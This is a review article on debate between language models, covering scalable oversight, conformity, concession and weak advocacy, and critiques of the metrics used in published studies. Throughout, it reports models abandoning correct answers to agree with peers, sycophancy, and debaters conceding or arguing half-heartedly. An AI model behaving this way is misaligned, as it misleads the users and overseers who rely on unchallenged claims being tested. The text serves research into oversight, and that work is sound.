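# Concession, conformity and weak advocacy by language models in debate

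## How language models are made to debate

Debate between language models is a family of methods in which two or more models, often copies of the same one, answer a question and respond to each other's answers before a judge or a vote settles the result. Some researchers use debate to get better answers from existing models, since one copy may catch another's mistake. Others want a way to supervise models that know more than the people checking them, a problem known as scalable oversight. They hope that a person who could not answer a question alone can still tell which of two opposed experts has the better argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats the two uses as distinct methods, and they differ in who picks the answer a model argues for.

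In free-answer debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and may revise their own. In assigned-side debate, the experimenter tells each model which answer to defend before a judge, even if the model would have chosen a different one. Both formats require the models to keep disagreeing while there is still something to disagree about, but models often fail to do this.

A school arithmetic problem can illustrate both. Courtney says that 48 people attended a concert, and Kelly says that Courtney overstated the number by 20%. If Kelly is right, 40 people attended, because 40 plus 20% of 40 is 48. It is easy to subtract 20% from 48 instead, which gives the wrong answer of 38.4.

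### Free-answer debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method. Each model first answers alone. A script then shows each model the others' answers and prompts it for a new response, repeating this for a set number of rounds. Most of the paper's tests used three copies of a 2023 ChatGPT model and two rounds. On a hundred grade-school maths problems, the debating models got 85% right, against 77% for a single model and 81% for a majority vote without discussion. The four-point lead over voting is about the size of the margin of error. On arithmetic the lead was much larger, at 82% against 69%. In some debates the group reached the right answer even though every model started out wrong, which could not have happened by voting on the initial answers.

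In the concert question, one of their failures, two models debated. The first wrote 1.2x = 48 and got 40; the second subtracted 9.6 from 48 and got 38.4. In the second round, the first model wrote that the other's answer was incorrect and that it would go back to the first method, but then it multiplied 48 by 0.8 and gave 38.4. The second model rounded its answer to 38. In the third round, both gave 38 and added that they agreed with the previous agents, and neither mentioned 40 again.

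Some of this comes from the prompt. For several tasks, Du and colleagues told each model to use the others' answers "as additional advice" and asked for an updated answer; the prompt for the concert question said "additional information" instead. They call it a consensus prompt, which is a fair name, since advice is usually meant to be followed and a request for an update sounds like a request for a change. A model that adopts its peer's figure is therefore partly doing what the prompt asked, so the wording needs to be considered before the move is counted as a defect of the model.

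Du and colleagues found that the models readily came to agree with one another, and described them as relatively "agreeable". They guessed that instruction tuning or training on human feedback might be the cause, but did not test this. They did compare two prompt wordings. Models agreed faster when the prompt asked for a response "based off" the others' opinions than when it used the phrase "additional advice", but their final answers were worse. However, when every copy gave the same answer to a factual question, it was very hard to persuade any of them to change it.

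Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, prompted models to disagree. They wanted to address the opposite of concession, where a lone model reviews its own wrong answer and keeps it. An affirmative debater spoke first and a negative debater replied. The researchers told both that they need not fully agree, since the aim was to find the correct answer. They also told the negative debater that it disagreed with the affirmative side and had to give reasons and an answer. After each round, a third model acting as judge either declared the question solved and ended the debate or let it continue. If the rounds ran out, the judge extracted an answer from the record. On 200 trick arithmetic questions, this method raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 26% to 37%, while self-review raised it to only 27.5%.

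Neither debater is assigned an answer here, so this is still free-answer debate, but the negative side is told to disagree. On the concert question, that instruction helps if the affirmative side opens with 38.4, but if it opens with the correct answer, 40, the negative side has to look for a wrong one. Liang and colleagues chose tasks on which the first instinct is usually mistaken. With GPT-4 in all three roles, the judge sided with the negative debater 124 times in 200 and with the affirmative 67 times. Telling one side to disagree would presumably help less on questions that models mostly get right at the first attempt. A prompt that made both sides disagree on every point gave worse translations than the milder default.

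### Assigned-side debate

The other format comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which was written before language models could hold a debate. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In this and later work, a judge is the person or model who decides which side is right, and is usually less informed or less capable than the debaters. The scheme assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

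In this original game the debaters choose what to argue, and both may argue for the same thing. Irving and colleagues did not want to train anything for deception, so "no one is forced to lie". In their own experiments, however, they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. The players revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that could see nothing else. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% of the time from six pixels chosen in debate. Fixing the roles made the test cleaner, because if an honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the winning strategy. It also helped with human players, who might otherwise both tell the truth out of habit and leave nothing to judge.

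Later experiments in ordinary language kept the fixed roles. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people, many of them from New York University's debate team, argue over reading-comprehension questions about stories that the judge had not read. The debaters were randomly assigned opposing answers, one of which was always wrong. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did the same with language models. Each model received nearly the same prompt, with the rules, the transcript so far and its assigned answer. Both models wrote at the same time, up to 150 words a turn for three rounds, and each had a scratchpad that the opponent and the judge never saw. A tool marked which quotations came from the story. The judge then read the transcript and picked an answer.

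The concert question comes from a public collection of school maths problems that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) turned into two-answer debates of this kind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Suppose the experimenter assigns 40 to a model named Alice and 38.4 to one named Bob. Alice sets up the equation. Bob's best argument is that the excess was a fifth of the number Courtney reported, so one should subtract a fifth of 48. Alice can reply that 38.4 plus 20% is about 46, not the 48 Courtney reported. A judge can check that multiplication even if they could not have written the equation, and Bob must now address the point or visibly avoid it.

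To measure what an opponent contributes, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is right in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The judge can ask questions, but nobody argues back. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in roughly the same position as this judge. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When models did the arguing, in the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, while model judges were right 76% and 54% of the time.

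*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that consultancy can be an artificially weak baseline when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse. Kenton and colleagues addressed this by keeping only transcripts where the assigned answer matched the one the model gave to a direct question. In these transcripts, the judge found the consultant about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges caught far more of the wrong answers but were somewhat less accurate on the right ones. This result is better evidence for the value of opposition than the headline comparison.

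Assigning sides guarantees that the judge sees two different answers, but it also means that one model must always defend a false answer, often when it would have given the other answer itself. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) notes that the debater with the true answer may not believe it either, and that a debater sincerely convinced of a false answer could argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the true one.

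### Why models might give way

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models helpful, honest and often agreeable. People score or rank a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and further training leads the first model to give responses that the second rates highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training rewards answers that sound right, which is why Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF.

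Training on human preferences may reward agreement. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with others at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that, in one set of preference data, raters somewhat favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs, all else equal, though they also favoured truthful ones. Anthropic's summary of the study reports sycophancy in all five assistants examined.

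Newer evidence suggests that raters' preferences contribute less to sycophancy than earlier work implied. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded responses from three preference datasets. The preferred response was more often the more agreeable one, but the margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result, and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user had a valid point. It is also unclear which part of training is responsible. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes most of the earlier evidence as observational and unable to separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the procedure that optimises against it.

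*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of sycophancy from agreement with a human user to agreement between models in a debate. It defines sycophancy in this setting as agreement so excessive that it overrides the agent's job in the debate. In every two-model pairing tested without a judge, more than half of the debates that began with one model giving the right answer did not end with both models agreeing on it.

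A model assigned to defend a wrong answer may resist because its training discourages false statements. Kenton and colleagues suspected that honesty training may have hampered their dishonest debaters, and they wanted the experiment repeated with helpful-only models, which learn to follow instructions without the usual training in honesty and harmlessness. A debater that stops opposing could therefore be too agreeable, or its honesty training could be working as intended.

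### What the failures look like in a transcript

Conformity means adopting an answer because peers gave it, when the model would otherwise have kept its own. It occurs mainly in free-answer debate. A model shows it by changing its answer between rounds to a figure from a peer's message, expressing agreement but giving no new reason. The first model in the concert debate is close to a textbook case, because it rejected its peer's answer and then reproduced it.

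Even so, the transcript doesn't show why the model switched. In another debate from Du and colleagues, the models are asked how many people a man lost to if he arm-wrestled 20 and beat 80% of them. One model answers 25, reads the other's answer of 4, and switches to 4, which is correct. This switch looks much like the one in the concert debate. The first model in the concert debate might also have arrived at 38.4 on a second attempt without seeing a peer's answer. Testing this requires a no-peer control, in which the experimenter asks the model to reconsider without showing it anyone else's answer.

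A debater concedes when it says during the debate that the opposing side is right or its own side is wrong. Bob concedes, for example, if he writes in round two that he has checked and now gets 40. Concession is the easiest failure to spot, at least when it is worded plainly, and under the rules of Irving and colleagues a debater who switches arguments loses. In this example, Bob's concession gives the judge the correct answer. But he might concede just as readily when the assigned answer is right and the model's own opinion is wrong. The judge would then learn only what the model already thought, which the judge could have found out more easily by asking it directly. A related failure is non-compliance, in which the model never argues for its side and instead refuses or argues for a third number.

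Weak advocacy means that a model argues its assigned side without conceding, but less well than it could. For example, Bob states that 20% off 48 is 38.4, repeats this in rounds two and three, and never mentions Alice's check. A reader sees three rounds of polite disagreement and can't tell from them that the same model could have done better. Showing that requires a comparison, such as the same model arguing for an answer it favours. Weak advocacy is worse when it comes from Alice, who has the right answer but never runs the check.

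Concession, conformity and weak advocacy all harm an overseer because an unchallenged claim looks like a tested one. The original debate design relies on the judge accepting claims that go unchallenged. In an informal game that Irving and colleagues played with human debaters, Alice and Bob could each reveal one pixel of a hidden photograph. If Alice described a pixel and Bob did not use his reveal to show that she was lying, the judge was to take her description as true. That inference is sound only if Bob would have challenged a lie.

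The mathematical model of debate has the same dependence. In a debate of two moves, Alice picks an argument x, Bob picks a reply y, and the judge applies some check H to the question q and both moves. Alice deserves to win if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, that is, if some argument of hers survives every possible reply. The judge sees only one reply and assumes that Bob chose the most damaging one, so that an argument that survives it would also survive the rest. If Bob chose carelessly, the judge has learned only that x survived a poor objection, which is little better evidence than a consultant's word.

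Real opposition requires each debater to make the best case it can for its side and to attack the other side's actual flaws. Even willing people fall short of this. Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the judges' errors in human debates to the honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence. When they used GPT-4 as the debaters, debate did no better than consultancy, and they could not say whether GPT-4 lacked the skill or their prompt had failed to draw it out. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo draft each argument sixteen times, kept the most persuasive draft, and found a clear advantage for debate.

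## Measuring how often debaters give up their answers

In free-answer debate, a script records each model's answer after every round, so these answers can be checked against an answer key to count how often a model gives up a correct one. Yao and colleagues used this kind of record to define three measures. The measures are useful but easy to misread. For example, one reached 86% for a pair of debaters whose accuracy had fallen by little more than a percentage point.

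### Three measures

After each round, Yao and colleagues place the group in one of four states:

- Positive agreement: every model gives the right answer.
- Negative agreement: the models agree on a wrong answer.
- Positive disagreement: the models differ, and at least one is right.
- Negative disagreement: the models differ, and all are wrong.

The disagreement collapse rate covers only the questions that start in positive disagreement, before any model has seen another's answer. It is the share of these that fail to end in positive agreement:

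collapse rate = |PD₀ ∩ (NA_end ∪ ND_end ∪ PD_end)| / |PD₀|

Here PD₀ is the set of questions that start in positive disagreement, the other letters stand for the states at the end, and the bars count the questions in a set. Suppose two debaters answer 1,000 questions, and on 200 of them one starts right and the other wrong. If 75 of the 200 end with both debaters giving the right answer, the other 125 count as collapsed, and the rate is 125/200, or 62.5%. The remaining 800 questions don't affect the rate.

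"Collapse" is a poor name for some of those 125, because they include any question on which both debaters kept their first answers and so neither gave in. If 75 of them end in agreement on the wrong answer and 50 end with the debaters still split, the right answer was lost in only 75 of the 200 debates, or 37.5%. Disagreement can even grow during a debate. In one test, *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found that a round of standard debate raised the share of questions with no majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2%.

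The example also shows that a high collapse rate can leave accuracy unchanged. Before the debate, an experimenter who picks one of the two debaters at random gets the right answer on 100 of the 200 questions. After it, the experimenter is right on the 75 questions where both debaters agree on the right answer and on half of the 50 where they still disagree, which is again 100. Two debaters who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would have a collapse rate of 50%, so it makes more sense to compare a pair's rate with 50% than with zero.

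The second measure, the negative agreement rate, looks at single rounds. Of the debates in positive disagreement after round r, it gives the share in which no model is right one round later:

negative agreement rate = |PD_r ∩ (NA_r+1 ∪ ND_r+1)| / |PD_r|

Yao and colleagues describe this rate as how often a model abandons a correct position, but the formula measures the whole group. If one of two debaters is right and they swap answers, one has abandoned a right answer, but the formula doesn't count the change because the group still contains a right answer. With three debaters, one of two correct models can switch to a wrong answer without affecting the rate. Anyone repeating the measurement would do better to count each model's moves from right to wrong and from wrong to right separately.

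For the third measure, the sycophancy score, another model (GPT-5-mini) reads the dialogue and rates how far a debater's new response merely echoes its peers, from 0 for independent reasoning to 100 for pure echo. The score is the average over rounds and peers:

sycophancy score = (1/R) Σ_r (1/N) Σ_n B(E_a,r+1, E_n,r)

E_a,r+1 is the debater's new response, E_n,r is peer n's previous one, B is the rating, R is the number of rounds, and N is the number of peers.

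### High collapse rates with flat accuracy

Yao and colleagues first ran five-round debates without telling the models how agreeable to be. They used two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The debates covered 1,000 questions from MMLU Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the validation set of CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. The "one model" columns give the accuracy of the best single model in the group. All figures are percentages.

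| Debaters | MMLU Pro: one model | After debate | Collapse rate | CommonsenseQA: one model | After debate | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.46 | 66.60 | 62.67 | 85.50 | 83.62 | 81.71 |
| Two Llama | 62.90 | 62.00 | 62.14 | 85.01 | 83.70 | 86.36 |
| Qwen and Llama | 66.46 | 65.80 | 55.31 | 85.50 | 81.00 | 80.41 |
| Three Qwen | 66.46 | 72.10 | 31.66 | 85.50 | 85.59 | 43.36 |
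| Three Llama | 62.90 | 65.20 | 36.62 | 85.01 | 84.52 | 49.35 |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.46 | 73.00 | 27.46 | 85.50 | 85.91 | 43.32 |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 66.46 | 70.40 | 33.33 | 85.50 | 84.93 | 51.57 |

Two Llama debaters on CommonsenseQA had the highest collapse rate, 86.36%, but their accuracy fell only from 85.01% to 83.70%, partly because copies of the same model seldom disagree at the start. On MMLU Pro, Yao and colleagues report that the failures made up only about 10% of all questions for pairs of identical models. The collapse rate was about 62%, so roughly 16% of questions started with one debater right and one wrong. A randomly chosen debater would have been right on half of these, or 8% of all questions, and the debate brought both debaters to the right answer on 6% of all questions. Even if every failure had ended with both debaters wrong, these questions would have lowered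 overall accuracy by about two percentage points.

*SLMJury* (2026) describes a similar case, in which copies of a small Qwen model graded answers. When the copies initially disagreed, the others persuaded the correct one to change its verdict 35–40% of the time. Overall accuracy fell from 87.81% to 87.04%.

The collapse rate is much lower with three debaters than with two. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that larger groups resist sycophancy better, but the rate may instead be lower because a group of three can start with a correct majority. If two models are right from the start and the third simply follows them, the debate ends in agreement on the right answer. Models that always copied the majority would have a collapse rate of 0% on those questions and 100% on questions where only one model started out right. Reporting separate rates for these two kinds of questions would show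 which explanation is right.

Collapse rates measured with and without a judge should not be compared directly. With a judge, the rate measures how often the judge picks a wrong answer over a right one, and lasting disagreement no longer counts because the judge always decides. Adding a judge who had to choose one of the debaters' answers raised accuracy for every group on both datasets, but the collapse rate also rose in five of the eight comparisons with three debaters.

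### What the sycophancy score adds

Across the CommonsenseQA debates, the sycophancy score and the negative agreement rate had a correlation of 0.902. Yao and colleagues conclude that debaters who move from right to wrong tend to do so through superficial agreement. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because the two measures partly describe the same events. To score sycophancy, GPT-5-mini is prompted to look for signs that a debater changed its response to match others. A debater that drops a right answer for a peer's wrong one fits that description whatever its reasons, so it tends to raise both measures.

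The score also depends on a single model's judgment of whether the reasoning was independent. GPT-5-mini returns only a number, so its judgment is hard to check, and the debaters had at most 100 words in which to show any reasoning of their own. Differences between groups could also produce a correlation between sycophancy scores and collapse without one causing the other. Llama had higher sycophancy scores than Qwen and collapsed more often, but the two models differ in many other ways. Pairs also had higher scores than groups of three and collapsed more often.

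A more informative test would compare switches within the same model. If switches from right to wrong scored much higher for empty agreement than switches from wrong to right, empty agreement would be a sign of a harmful switch. If both scored high, the measure would mostly be detecting that the model had switched answers.

### Mixing strong and weak models

Yao and colleagues' two models were of roughly similar ability, but Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, mixed three models of widely differing ability. On school maths problems, GPT-4o-mini alone got 93% right, Llama-3.1-8B 76% and Mistral-7B 34%. They put the models in groups of three for two rounds of debate, using Du and colleagues' "additional advice" wording, and compared the majority vote before and after the debate. Each result is an average over five samples of 100 questions.

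On CommonsenseQA, debate lowered the accuracy of the vote in all ten groups, though many of the drops were within the margin of error. Groups without GPT-4o-mini had the larger losses. On MMLU, an older and easier test than MMLU Pro, accuracy fell from 51.8% to 43.6% for two Llamas and a Mistral, and from 40% to 28% for one Llama and two Mistrals. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini and a Mistral lost about two percentage points on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU. But three Mistrals lost nine points on MMLU, so debate can lower accuracy even when the debaters are equally able. On maths, debate raised accuracy in six of the ten groups.

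When models did change between right and wrong, they went from right to wrong more often than the reverse. Some of this is expected from chance alone, because a model that is usually right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If a model that is right on 80 questions in 100 changed one answer in ten at random, it would lose eight right answers and gain at most two, with no peer involved. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that models changed 37% of their MMLU-Pro answers when they reconsidered them without seeing a peer's answer, which is why a no-peer control matters. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) criticises Wynn and colleagues' study, among others, for lacking a control that separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of what peers wrote.

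Wynn and colleagues have better evidence of social influence, which comes from when models switched answers. A model was most likely to drop a correct answer when no other model in its group shared it, and less likely to do so as more of them agreed with it. Models that kept their correct answers in the first round were also less able to do so in the second. But a question that only one model answers correctly is probably hard, and that model may have been unsure of its answer before it read the others' responses.

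The researchers then tried to counter sycophancy by telling each model that it would receive a fixed payoff for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise the total. The idea came from political science, where paying people for correct answers makes their replies to factual questions less partisan. Changes from right to wrong answers did not fall significantly, and in many cases they increased.

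This result would be expected if a model takes its peers' agreement as evidence and follows them in order to be correct. Telling such a model to care more about correctness gives it no reason to trust its peers less. The result does not rule out sycophancy, though, since a payoff mentioned in a prompt is not a real incentive, and the new prompt still asked for "an updated answer".

### How early majorities settle the result

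Scripted peers make it easier to see how much a majority matters, because the experimenter controls what the model reads. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, asked models 3,299 multiple-choice questions alone, then asked them again after six scripted peers had all given the same wrong answer. Their conformity rate is the share of answers lost:

conformity rate = |right alone ∩ wrong with peers| / |right alone|

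The largest models in each of five families gave up an average of 23.5% of their right answers, ranging from 10% for Llama-3.1-405B to 39.7% for Gemma2-27B. Smaller models could give up far more, as Qwen2-7B did when it lost 95.3%, compared with 28.9% for Qwen2-72B. When the peers had answered correctly for five rounds before uniting on a wrong answer, the average rose to 31.3%, and Llama3-70B's rate rose from 14.7% to 44.4%. Conformity generally increased with the number of peers who agreed, but Qwen2-72B's rate rose to about 40% when one of the six peers dissented.

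Weng and colleagues also report an average of 47.2% in what they call the doubt condition, where the peers gave wrong answers in the early rounds and the right one at the end. A model that then answered wrongly had rejected a correct majority, so the figure measures misplaced distrust, although it is easy to mistake for the highest rate of conformity.

A theory from the previous year suggests why repetition should have so much force. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, treat a model as choosing among possible interpretations of a question, each written θ, and then answering according to the interpretation it finds most plausible. After reading its peers' responses z₁ to z_n to a question x, it gives each interpretation a weight proportional to

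P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(z_n | θ)

Each response multiplies an interpretation's weight by the probability of that response under the interpretation. If a response is twice as likely under a mistaken interpretation as under the correct one, one peer who gives it doubles the odds of the mistake, five multiply them by 32, and ten multiply them by 1,024. By then the question itself has little influence. Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows without limit, what the model writes next depends only on the interpretation behind those responses. They also show that average accuracy falls as more models in the group share a misconception.

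The multiplication would be sound if the peers' answers were independent. But copies of one model make the same mistakes, so ten of them repeating an error provide little more evidence than one. On this account, a model can conform without being sycophantic, because it counts the same evidence too many times. The theorems describe very large groups and an idealised reader, so Estornell and Liu also ran an experiment. They showed a model eleven responses and varied how many gave a randomly chosen answer. The more often that answer appeared, the more likely the model was to repeat it. Since the answer was chosen at random, the model cannot have repeated it merely because it was right.

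Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, studied majorities that formed without a script. Their models solved puzzles in which each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies or a spy who may do either. The models, usually in groups of three, proposed a full solution and then debated the characters one at a time. A model that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer over 97% of the time. For models that began in a wrong majority, that rate ranged from 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 34.4% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

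A model in a wrong majority is wrong itself, so the 3.6% measures how often it corrected a shared error, not how often it gave up a right answer. The prompt may have made correction harder, because it listed the majority's view of each character already discussed under the label "consensus". Debate still raised the share of puzzles these groups solved completely from 17% to 69% with four characters and from 3% to 36% with eight. Groups that started without a clear majority also did better in the end, after adjusting for their initial accuracy and other factors.

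A wrong majority might survive without discussion if its members simply keep their answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares models that debated with models that could not communicate. When most of a group started with the same wrong answer, debate ended with everyone giving it 76% of the time, for both Qwen and Llama models. Without communication, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama. Much of the convergence would therefore have happened anyway, but seeing the others' answers added 22 percentage points for Qwen and 33 for Llama.

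*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) separates how often models change their verdicts from the direction of the change. Each of seven models gave a verdict, saw the verdicts of the other six and could then revise its own. When there was a clear majority, 260 of the 270 changes went towards it. Random changes would mostly have gone the other way, because more models start inside a majority than outside it. But most of the changing also occurred when models reconsidered without seeing the other verdicts, so peers mainly determined which verdict a model switched to.

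The majority is still a reasonable guide. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, held debates on 1,754 questions among three models from different companies. They gave the models contrasting personas, including one that resists conformity, and required each model to state whether and why it had changed its position. After two rounds, the models were still split two to one on 39.1% of the questions, so models do not always converge. The lone dissenter was right in 25.5% of these splits. Always siding with the dissenter would have been a bad policy, but doing so only when the dissenter was right would have added ten percentage points to the accuracy of majority voting.

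### When a slight lean becomes a consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, asks how strong conformity must be before a group turns a slight initial preference into near-unanimity. The paper borrows a model from physics that describes how the atoms in a magnet align. Let m be the group's average opinion between two options, where +1 and −1 mean unanimity and 0 means an even split. In simplified form, the next round's average is

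m_next = tanh[(λzm + h) / T]

Here λ is how strongly each peer's answer influences a model, z is the number of peers each model sees, h is the models' own preference, and T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1 and barely changes small numbers. If the models have almost no preference of their own, each round therefore multiplies a small lean toward one answer by about λz/T. The lean fades if this ratio is below 1, but if it is above 1, the lean grows until the group has nearly settled on an answer.

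For instance, a 55–45 split means m = 0.1. If λz/T is 1.5, the split grows to about 79–21 after five rounds and settles near 93–7. If λz/T is 0.5, the split is almost even after two rounds. More peers, stronger conformity and less randomness all push a group towards lock-in. In the formula, leans towards right and wrong answers grow in the same way.

Okawa's controlled tests used choices with no right answer, such as picking between two neutral symbols or deciding whether Jane or John should do a set of tasks. As predicted, weak preferences grew into near-consensus within a few rounds at low temperature, and higher temperatures suppressed the effect. The change was gradual, as the theory predicts for small groups, so a designer should not expect three debaters to behave very differently on either side of 1. Okawa saw a similar pattern in practical tasks. For example, when ten GPT-4.1 Nano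 models built share portfolios together at low temperature, they settled on a heavy weighting of American companies within one or two rounds.

Low temperature also makes each model's own choices less random. Identical models with a slight preference may then all pick the same option even if λ is zero, so a final consensus is not enough to demonstrate conformity. Growth in bias from round to round is better evidence. Okawa also estimated λ from the debates and found it positive for Llama and highest for DeepSeek, but negative for the GPT models. Under the formula, a group with a negative λ could never cross the threshold, but GPT-4.1 Nano groups showed lock-in too, so the formula probably omits something about how those models reach agreement.

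## Separating peer influence from reconsideration and good reasons

A model in a free-answer debate may change its answer because its peers correctly pointed out a mistake, or because it would have changed the answer on its own. In one large experiment with a no-peer control, counting every change as conformity would have overstated conformity by a factor of about two and a half.

### A debate with a no-peer control

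That experiment is *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on 1,048 of them. The researchers had second-round data for 1,040 of these, which gave 5,200 cases, each made up of one copy and one question. They then continued every case in three separate ways from the same first answer:

1. **Alone:** the copy saw the question and its own earlier answer, and the prompt asked it to reconsider.
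2. **With answers:** the prompt also listed the other four copies' answers.
3. **With reasons:** the prompt also included the other copies' reasoning.

The rest of the prompt stayed the same. If a copy changed its answer when alone, the researchers attributed the change to reconsideration, whatever the copy did in the other conditions. They counted a case as conformity only if the copy kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer when it saw the list. They counted cases separately if the copy switched to a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning.

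| Least information that changed the answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own earlier answer only | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' answers and reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The copy changed its answer with no peer present in 36.98% of cases. Of the 3,277 cases that stayed stable, 960 (29.3%) switched to a peer's answer after the copy saw the list. Without the no-peer control, the researchers would have seen 2,436 changes after copies read their peers' answers and could have attributed all of them to conformity.

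Even 960 is probably too high, because a copy that keeps its answer in one trial may change it in the next. In the published counts, the copy changed its answer after seeing its peers' answers but not when alone in 1,094 cases, and did the opposite in 581. If the peers' answers had no effect, these numbers should be about equal. The excess of 513 cases, about 10% of the total, is a rough estimate of the peers' net effect. Peers who agree with a copy may make it more likely to keep its answer, which would offset some of the changes caused by peers who disagree. The estimate also leaves out cases where peers affected only which answer the copy switched to. Running each copy alone a second time would show more directly how many of the 960 were due to chance.

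### How much models change on their own

The researchers asked GPT-4o each of 198 very hard science questions three times in identical fresh calls. Even at temperature zero, the least random setting, 22.4% of the pairs of answers to the same question disagreed. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the researchers showed it its earlier answer and asked it to "answer this question again", and 16.7% when they asked it to "reconsider" instead. A no-peer control therefore has to use the same instruction as the debate, or the comparison will mix the effect of the peers with the effect of the wording.

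These rates are lower than 37% partly because they cover every question in the set. The main experiment kept only questions on which the copies had already disagreed, where their answers were presumably least settled.

Other models behaved very differently on the same test. Alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. The models differed less in how often they adopted a peer's answer in the cases that had stayed stable, about 22% for DeepSeek and 39% for Qwen. Qwen3-Plus also changed its answer less often when it could see its peers' answers (47.83%) than when it was alone. For a model like this, the rate of change in a debate is almost useless as a measure of conformity, and peers may make its answers more stable.

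### When following a peer helps

Of the 960 adoptions, 349 were switches from wrong to right and 295 from right to wrong, but a copy could adopt the right answer only if a peer had it. In 891 of the 1,811 cases where a copy began wrong and stayed wrong when it answered alone, no peer was correct. In the other 920, the copy adopted the right answer 38% of the time. Copies that began right adopted a wrong answer in 20% of cases.

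Part of that gap arises because copies that were right usually had more peers agreeing with them. After the researchers adjusted for the number of supporters, GPT-4o still followed correct peers somewhat more readily than incorrect ones. Helpful adoption exceeded harmful adoption by 8.75 percentage points when copies saw only answers and by 8.33 points when they also saw reasons. In tests with other models and question sets, helpful adoptions were always at least as common as harmful ones, but the samples were too small to rule out that the two were equally common.

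A further test used constructed peers to find out what persuades a model that is wrong. The researchers chose 250 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and had kept answering wrongly when alone. They then used the answer key to write the answers of four peers. GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on how many of the four were right:

| Correct peers out of four | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
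| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

Whether there was no correct peer or one, three peers gave the same wrong answer, and only the fourth peer's answer differed. If GPT-4o could reliably recognise the right answer when it saw it, one correct peer should have been enough, but accuracy rose by only 8.4 points. It rose by 47.2 points when there were as many right answers as wrong ones. GPT-4o seems to have relied mainly on how many peers gave each answer. Its initial answer was wrong in all 250 cases, so following a correct peer could only help, and these figures don't apply to debates in general.

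*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that smaller models are similarly affected by how many peers are wrong. It measured how often a model gave in to wrong peers when some of its seven peers were allies who disagreed with them. Models with up to 4 billion parameters gave in 25.2% of the time with two allies but only 3.5% with four, when the wrong answer no longer had a majority. Models with at least 27 billion parameters gave in only 7.1% of the time with no allies, and less often with each ally added.

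Peers' reasoning did not clearly tend to lead GPT-4o towards the truth. In the 487 cases in which it switched only after reading reasons, it moved to the right answer 146 times and away from it 166 times. The researchers also tested whether reasons with little content could persuade it. They picked 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, told it that it had previously given the right answer, and showed it one peer with a wrong answer. It adopted the wrong answer 64.8% of the time when the peer merely asserted that the answer was correct. That rose to 78.2% when the peer added filler, such as a remark that the option fitted the overall context of the question, and to 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but mistaken argument.

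The filler did not affect every model this way. It lowered adoption by DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 23.8% to 11.8% and made little difference to Qwen3-Plus. The mistaken argument was still more persuasive than the filler for all three models. GPT-4o's rates are also inflated, because in 193 of the 500 cases the peer's wrong answer was GPT-4o's own original answer. In those cases, it may have been returning to its earlier view.

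### Debate against voting and working alone

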